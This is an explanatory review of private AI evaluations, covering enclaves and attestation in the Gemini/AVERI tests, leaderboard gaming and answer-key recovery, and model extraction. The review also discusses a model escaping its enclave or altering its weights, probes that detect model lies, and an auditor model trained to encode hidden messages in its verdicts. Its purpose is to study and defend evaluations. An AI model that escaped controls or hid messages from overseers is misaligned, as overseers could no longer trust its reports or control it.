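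The final values go into the attestation report. An auditor who sees the same value twice knows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. *Reproducible builds* let the auditor link the value to source code they can read. A build turns source code into a program the machine can run, and two builds of the same source can normally differ in small ways, for instance because each contains the time it was made. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who builds the published source gets an identical file with an identical hash. AVERI could then read the source, build it and compare the hash with the one in the report. It could also leave the building to others, since one honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

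Each side also checks that the report contains its nonce, a fresh random number that shows the report isn't an old one. PySyft's procedure releases data only if every measurement matches, because an altered operating system could copy the prompts even if PySyft itself is genuine. The check must happen before the upload because an auditor can't take its prompts back after discovering the problem.

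Users can't check every layer this way. Intel and AMD keep the source code of their lowest-level processor software secret, so users have to trust the companies. The report does show which version is running, and a user can refuse versions older than a chosen one. Every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to target one of them with a special copy.

In the Gemini tests, the operating system fell short of this design. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of Confidential Space, the system that ran in the enclave, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not rebuild that version to confirm that it came from the published source.

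Trask and colleagues also speculate that attestation could help contain very advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or escape its restrictions, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt immediately. The measurements they describe don't provide this protection, because they record each layer only as it loads. A model might change the code after the report was sent, just as an administrator with remote access could. Preventing this would require measuring the software continuously as it ran.

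### Approving code that nobody else can read

In the simplest use of an enclave, both sides read all the code, but in a model test each side's code may itself contain secrets.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking programs into small pieces. Even a secret model runs on ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers, which are available in open-source libraries like PyTorch. The developer keeps secret which operations the model uses and in what order.

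The two sides can therefore agree on an *allow-list* of operations that cannot send data out of the enclave. It includes adding two lists of numbers but not opening an internet connection. The developer blacks out the secret parts of its code before the auditor sees it. OpenMined's syft-restrict program checks that the hidden parts use only operations on the allow-list. The auditor still doesn't know how the model works, but knows that the hidden code has no direct way to send the auditor's questions anywhere.

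The auditor can hide parts of its own code in the same way, but its list of allowed operations must leave out those that would reveal the model as well as those that use the network. The auditor receives the results, so hidden code that could read the weights could copy some of them into the results without using the internet.

An allow-list controls where data can go, but the developer could still use the hidden code to cheat. Using only addition, the developer could raise the chance that every response begins with "Sorry", so that the model refuses more dangerous requests than it normally does. The hidden code could also send a signal through its running time, for example by repeating a pointless multiplication a million times whenever a prompt mentions explosives. The operator of the machine might notice the delay without being able to read the prompt.

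Google's inference code did not meet even the basic requirement. Gemini uses Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them all with open-source ones turned out to be too much engineering work for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check all of it against a list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.

For that part of the code, AVERI had to rely on Google or on other barriers around the program. Google's server software communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it did not need the internet to answer prompts. That alone would not stop hidden code from opening another connection. A sandbox with no network access, like the one in Attestable Audits, might be easier than rewriting Gemini. AVERI would then have to check the sandbox but not the code inside it.

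### Google as developer, landlord and inspector

Enclave protection depends on the cloud company not acting against the user. In the Gemini tests, that company was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts.

| Google's role | What AVERI had to trust |
|---|---|
| Developer | The weights were the agreed ones, and the uninspected code did nothing improper |
| Cloud operator | Nobody at Google would attack the machine |
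| Supplier of the enclave's operating system | The published version came from the published source |
| Operator of the attestation services | The report described the machine that received the prompts |

The last role matters most. In PySyft's general design, each side checks the manufacturer's signature itself, without depending on a central service. In the Gemini tests, Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google, but this understates the consequence. If AVERI accepted Google's word about the hardware, Google could in principle have approved a machine with no protection at all, without help from Intel or NVIDIA. The software included NVIDIA's attestation tools, which may have given AVERI a separate check on the graphics chip, but the paper doesn't describe how AVERI used them.

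Google also had physical access to the machine. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company could not recover the data even by inspecting the memory, but the TEE.fail attack on Intel TDX needs the physical access that Google had.

There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it would have had a lot to lose. Reading the prompts would have taken a deliberate plan, probably with help from several teams, so the enclave protects against accidental leaks much better than an API test does. It protects less well against a developer determined to cheat, and a developer has more reason to cheat when a test decides whether it may release its best model than when the test covers a small model already on sale.

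*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." It does not mention that this is true only if the hardware's protections held, the uninspected code worked as intended and Google's own services reported accurately.

Some of these problems look fixable. In 2024 the attestation services belonged to Microsoft and NVIDIA, neither of which had a model or a dataset in the test. According to the 2024 report by Trask and colleagues, anyone could run such a service. An auditor could run its own, or choose one that the developer doesn't control.

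Moving the test to another company's cloud would be harder, because developers want to keep their weights on their own machines. But an enclave is supposed to make it safe to use someone else's machine. If a developer will not trust its weights to an enclave on a rival's cloud, an auditor has a similar reason to hesitate before trusting its prompts to an enclave on the developer's cloud.

Using an independent cloud would still not show that the tested model was the one customers use. Trask and colleagues don't describe checking whether the enclave's weights match those behind Google's public service. AVERI could make a rough check without exposing its secrets by sending the same harmless questions to both models and comparing the responses. But a developer could still cheat by making the two models differ only on dangerous questions.

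Most of what is known about the tests comes from the organisations that ran them. The technical paper has 30 authors, 15 of whom list Google as an affiliation, and Andrew Trask, the first author, lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined also names Google among the early funders of PySyft. The authors do disclose the main technical limits. MINT Research, which was not a partner, also points out Google's place in the chain of trust.

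### Whether the Gemini tests were the first

Google DeepMind and OpenMined call these the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Trask and colleagues more cautiously say they believe this was the first use of the technology to protect one organisation's frontier-class proprietary weights and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

The qualifications matter because parts of this had been done before. The 2024 rehearsal used the same general method with public files. MLCommons had evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside Confidential Space through MedPerf, its platform for testing medical AI on private data. By June 2026, Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, had run GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes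 that work. GLM-5.1 was probably much larger than the model in Google's test, but its weights weren't secret.

None of these earlier cases contradicts the careful version of the claim, but "frontier-class" is a generous term for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google described it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been generally available for more than a year when the partners announced the tests. A developer risks less with such a model than with its newest and strongest one.

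Private tests of open-weight models don't require either side to risk its secrets, so OpenMined goes too far when it says that every earlier AI evaluation required one side to do so.

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues say their system adds less than 5% extra computation, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the Gemini tests. It may be about right for ordinary use, as the enclave times in TRUCE suggest, but the overhead depends heavily on how the software works.

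McCann-Sayles and Verma report measurements from Pour Demain's project. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have an interest in showing it works well. The times below appear to come from a second model, with GLM-5.1's slowdown given separately.

| How the model ran | No enclave protection | Enclave protection | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
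| Normally | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Without recorded instructions | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% | Not reported |
| With a tool that reads its internal activity | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The difference comes from the connection between the main processor and the graphics chip. The chip calculates at nearly full speed in an enclave, but the enclave has to encrypt everything that crosses the connection. To produce one token, the processor has to give the chip hundreds of instructions. Software normally records the whole sequence once and then starts the recording with a single instruction for each token, so encryption adds little delay. The delay is much longer if the processor sends each instruction separately.

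Pour Demain wanted to study the model's internal activity as well as its responses, so it used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's institute that copies this activity as each layer runs. The tool has to turn off the recordings because they would skip the code that makes these copies. Turning them off makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, and the enclave then adds another third. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version could keep the recordings for the layers it isn't studying.

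AVERI's test needed only prompts and responses, so it doesn't show whether Google would allow this deeper access. Pour Demain's project suggests the extra computing time would be tolerable. But an auditor would receive far more information about the model, and the developer would have to decide how much of it could leave the enclave.

Model size is another obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 40 billion 16-bit weights, so a model with a trillion such weights would need at least 25 of these chips. GLM-5.1 ran in an enclave that covered eight newer chips, but the largest models may need many machines linked by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues name this as their next goal. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model, and called for research on the problem.

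For now, they consider people a bigger bottleneck than hardware, because negotiating the legal agreements and reviewing the code take so long. They would like checking an enclave to become as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser, and people on the 2024 call had asked for something similar. A padlock would save time, but an auditor would also need to know who issued the attestation. In the Gemini tests Google issued it itself, and a padlock would have hidden that, the most important fact about those tests.

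NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced in March that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would study private evaluation methods with OpenMined and use the results to help develop voluntary standards. The announcement did not report a test. In Illinois, a law signed in July will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 1, 2028. MINT Research quotes Tryens's complaint that rules like this require security and privacy but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

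## What test results reveal about hidden queries and hidden models

Even if the enclave in the Gemini tests worked perfectly, Google could learn something about AVERI's prompts from the report it received, and AVERI could learn something about the model from the responses. Enclaves and encryption cannot hide information contained in the agreed results. A single score usually reveals little, but a developer that can repeat the test, or an auditor that receives very detailed results, can learn much more.

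### Picking the best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users write a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. An AI model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the version they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. They could not check whether Meta published the highest score because they could not see the scores of the private versions.

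Picking the highest score exaggerates a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The highest score will on average exceed the true one by

σ × ∫ 27x φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0σ,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. If a model's true score on 1,000 questions is 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points and the best of 27 scores would average about 82.5%.

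Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard operator's reply, correctly points out that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 21 points, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance.

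The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but they put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high.

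The simulated gain was larger because the simulated versions differed in real ability, so picking the highest scorer usually meant picking a better model. LMArena considers this a useful service to developers. Willison objected that it gives developers a strong incentive to game the leaderboard, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information.

LMArena also argues that the luck fades as new users vote. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. If the final score combines 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, half of the lucky advantage remains. Counting only the new votes would remove all of it.

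If an auditor reruns the winning model on the same 1,000 private questions, the new score will mostly reflect the same luck, so the auditor needs a new set of questions for the published score. The winner's advantage from luck may be smaller when the models are similar, because similar models tend to do well on the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

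Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. If three versions were equally good, the highest of their scores would be only about 0.85σ too high. Many of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows.

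Private testing also gives a developer more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to real users' votes.

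### Recovering the answer key

An exact score on 1,000 yes-or-no questions can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000 correct answers, so it contains at most log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits of information. One bit is enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the answer key can contain 1,000 bits. A single score therefore reveals at most 1% of the key's information.

A developer that can submit 1,000 times can recover the whole answer key. Suppose a test has four yes-or-no questions, and the developer answers "yes" to all of them and gets two right. It then changes one answer at a time, returning to the original answers after each submission. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer to that question is correct.

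| Submission | Answers | Score | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | Two answers are "yes" |
| 2 | **No**, yes, yes, yes | 3 | Answer 1 is "no" |
| 3 | Yes, **no**, yes, yes | 1 | Answer 2 is "yes" |
| 4 | Yes, yes, **no**, yes | 3 | Answer 3 is "no", so answer 4 is "yes" |

The same method recovers 1,000 answers with 1,000 submissions. The developer can then submit a program that outputs the right answers in order, without ever reading a question. SealCall's controller can recover hidden references from similarity scores in much the same way.

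This attack needs a stable question order, exact scores and control over each answer. The auditor can shuffle the questions, but that is not enough if the developer's program can recognise a question by its text. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model to a sealed test of 1,000 questions, one of them altered to fail every question that mentions ricin. If the copies score 80.0% and 79.4%, the developer learns that at least six questions mention ricin, as long as the model gives the same responses each time.

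A developer can also raise its score without learning any single answer for certain. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on Kaggle's competition leaderboards. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each list kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

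With k random lists and n questions, the score rises above 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n). By a standard approximation, 100 random lists can raise the score on 1,000 questions to about 57%. The attacker would still score only 50% on new questions of the same kind.

### Rounding and limits on submissions

Rounding scores to the nearest whole percent leaves 101 possible values, or about 6.7 bits. It introduces an error of up to half a percentage point and barely slows the attacks.

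With 1,000 questions, the developer can keep changing answers until the rounded score moves from 50% to 51%, which means that exactly 505 answers are right. If it then changes one more answer, the score falls back to 50% if the change was wrong and stays at 51% if it was right. From this point, each submission reveals one answer, as with exact scores. The majority-vote attack also works despite this rounding, since it only needs scores that are accurate to within 1/√n, or 3.2 points for 1,000 questions.

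A limit on submissions is more effective. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general argument for this. If the results released so far contain k bits, the developer could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of results. If it chooses its next model on the basis of those results, there are at most 2ᵏ models it could choose. If the chance of a misleading score is β for any one of these models, it is at most 2ᵏβ for the model the developer submits.

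Combining this with a standard bound on β gives a guaranteed margin of error of

ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n],

where δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. The table uses 1,000 questions and a 5% chance.

| Results already released | Margin if they were exact scores | Margin if they were "pass" or "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 7.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 3 | 11.0 points | 5.4 points |
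| 10 | 19.1 points | 7.3 points |

These are worst cases, and an honest developer's score would normally be much more accurate. The calculation also assumes that the developer has seen only the results, so it suits a sealed test but not an API test in which the developer receives the questions. A submission limit adds no noise to the scores, but it gives the developer fewer measurements of its progress. If the auditor releases only "pass" or "fail", the developer cannot tell whether it passed by one point or by twenty.

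Truong and colleagues discuss randomizing the score, for instance by using different hidden questions for each test. If the auditor draws 500 questions from a pool of 1,000, and the model would score 80% on the whole pool, the draw adds a margin of error of about 2.5 points. This hides the effect of changing a single answer. But a developer can reduce the margin to 0.25 points by submitting the same model 100 times and averaging the scores, so the auditor would still need to limit the number of submissions.

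### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose a way to answer many more queries with one hidden set, which they call a reusable holdout. The auditor needs a practice set of the same kind as the hidden set, and compares the model's practice score p with its hidden score h. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, returns

- p, if the difference between h and p is below a threshold T, with a little random noise added to the threshold
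- h plus random noise, otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model scores 82% on the practice set. If it scores 80% on the hidden set, the developer gets back 82% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 74%, the developer might get back 73.2%, which warns it that the model has overfitted to the practice set. (The paper's introduction says that the algorithm adds noise to the practice score in this case, but this appears to be a slip, since the developer already knows that score.)

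The number of queries the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size. An auditor with 1,000 questions cannot work out from these growth rates how many tests it can safely run. To get this protection, the developer has to accept noisy scores and errors of up to about T. With a threshold of 4 points, the developer cannot reliably tell whether a model is one or three points worse on the hidden set.

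AILuminate already has the two matching sets of prompts that Thresholdout needs, one for practice and one for official grading. MLCommons could use the official prompts to confirm or reject a practice score, and give an exact grade only once. It would still have to keep the official prompts off the developer's servers, because Thresholdout protects only against leaks through scores.

### The Ladder

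A leaderboard needs to know only how good each developer's best model is. Blum and Hardt use this to design a simpler method, the Ladder, which updates a score only when a new submission is clearly better than the last one that counted. Let r_t be the error rate of submission t on the hidden questions, R_t the error rate the developer sees, and η the minimum improvement, or step. Then

- R_t = r_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if r_t < R_{t−1} − η
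- R_t = R_{t−1}, otherwise.

Suppose the step is 2 percentage points and the developer's best error rate so far is 20%. If its next model has an error rate of 19%, the leaderboard still shows 20%. If the model after that has an error rate of 17.3%, the leaderboard shows 18%. The developer can't see small improvements, and it gets no score for a model that is worse than its best one.

With a well-chosen step, the error in the best score after k submissions is at most of the order of

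(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions hardly matters in this formula. For 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the bound by about 12%. Under the majority-vote attack, the bias on an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k until the score approaches 100%, so the same increase in submissions could make the bias ten times as large.

The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to help an auditor with only 1,000 questions. After 100 submissions, the full formula in Blum and Hardt's proof allows an error of more than 30 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. Their experiments were more encouraging. When they used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle photo competition, the ranking was almost the same as on the ordinary leaderboard. In a simulated majority-vote attack on 4,000 answers, the Ladder's error stayed within the range they expected from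 chance.

Both experiments used a version that sets the step automatically, requiring an improvement of more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the best earlier one. If the two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 questions, the new one must get about ten more right than the earlier one.

A developer could exploit this version by changing two answers at a time. If both changes are right, the error rate falls by 2/n, which exceeds the required improvement of about 1.4/n, so the score updates and the developer keeps both changes. If either change is wrong, the score stays the same and the developer undoes both. Starting from random guesses on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the developer would expect both changes to be right in about 125 of the 500 pairs, which would raise its score from 50% to 75%. A fixed step of 2 points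 prevents this, because two answers change the score by only 0.2 points. Blum and Hardt's proof covers only the fixed step, and they describe this version's significance test as mainly heuristic.

The Ladder also assumes that each developer has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a company submits through four subsidiaries, the test would need about four times as many questions.

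For a safety audit that happens a few times a year, a strict submission limit and a rounded score are probably enough. The reusable holdout and the Ladder make more sense for a leaderboard that accepts hundreds of submissions, if its test set has many thousands of questions.

### What detailed results reveal about a model

Auditors can learn about a hidden model from its results too. To choose the next token, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a large table of weights, which gives a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. If d is 5,000, an auditor who collects complete lists of raw scores for 6,000 varied prompts will find that the last 1,000 lists are weighted sums of the first 5,000. The auditor thus learns d, a basic fact about the model's architecture, without seeing any weights.

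Some auditors also want to look inside the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators need to study a model's internal workings to find risks that its responses do not show. Farrell's organisation, Pour Demain, later designed a way to do this in an enclave, and McCann-Sayles and Verma list four kinds of access it allows. The last column of the table is an inference from how each technique works.

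| Access | What the auditor does | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Copies the model's internal numbers as each layer runs | The number of layers and their width |
| Representation steering | Changes those numbers and watches how the responses change | Which internal signals control a behaviour |
| Expert-routing analysis | Records which parts of the model process each token | How many such parts there are and what they specialise in |
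| Input gradients | Measures how a tiny change in the input would affect the output | How strongly the model reacts to each part of the input |

An auditor with enough of these measurements could copy parts of the model, much as the hospital in Narasimhan's example recovered the laboratory's weights. If a step multiplies 5,000 input numbers by a table of weights, the auditor could work out the table from recordings of 5,000 sufficiently different inputs and their outputs. Whole layers are harder to copy because they contain other kinds of steps, but a developer still has good reason to limit what leaves the enclave.

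Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors exported data. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar system, with a standard interface for taking measurements and an export process meant to limit how much of the model an auditor could extract.

The amount of data that has to leave the enclave depends mainly on where the auditor does the analysis. If a layer produces 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each for every token, recording that layer for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens creates 5 gigabytes. If the auditor analyses the recordings inside the enclave and exports one "yes" or "no" per prompt, only 125 bytes have to leave.

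Recording internal activity made GLM-5.1 about a third slower in the enclave than outside it. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the slowdown without such tools at 5–7%, but this may be too low for newer hardware. A preprint on Phala's website reports losses of 13–25% for language models on Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the H200s that Pour Demain used. Because GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, the project did not test whether a developer would trust the export controls to protect a secret model.

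Auditors may not need all this data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They first gave the probes only the replies, then added the word probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output. Only the first hidden layer they added was crucial. In a separate test on small classifiers, more queries and larger probes helped more than internal access in measuring unfair differences between groups.

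Internal access mattered most when the probe had to detect cheating by the developer, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The target models were again small classifiers, so the result may not hold for large language models, but an auditor of a secret model has most reason to worry about this kind of deception.

### Verdicts that carry other information

Even if an audit returns only a single "yes" or "no", that answer can carry information unrelated to the question. Suppose an "auditor in a box", a language model running in an enclave, checks a developer's private records and reports once a week whether the developer has trained on certain personal data. The auditor who supplied the model could secretly train it to report a violation whenever the records mention a particular training technique. The developer could appeal and prove that it had not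 used the personal data, but by then the auditor would know that the records mention the technique.

Using an open model makes this harder, because both sides can examine it and test it on invented records. But the developer can also practise on its own copy until it finds text that tricks the model into a favourable verdict. Keeping the model secret makes such tricks harder to find, but it also gives both sides less reason to trust the model. One possible compromise is to use five models, each from a different organisation, and release only the majority verdict, so that at least three would have to cooperate to send a hidden message.

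The format of the result also affects how much it can leak. If a written report has 128 places where either of two words would fit equally well, the choice of words can encode 128 bits, enough for an encryption key, and readers would probably notice nothing unusual. If only a weekly "yes" or "no" can leave the enclave, sending the same key would take 128 verdicts, or almost two and a half years. The verdict should also come out at a fixed time, because a delay could encode information too.

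Limits like these protect large secrets well. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. Even if a program written to leak them could use every possible value of a score rounded to a whole percentage, it would need about 17 billion tests to send them all. But whether a developer uses a particular training technique takes only one bit to convey, and one false verdict can reveal it. To protect a secret that small, the developer has to trust the program that produces the verdict.
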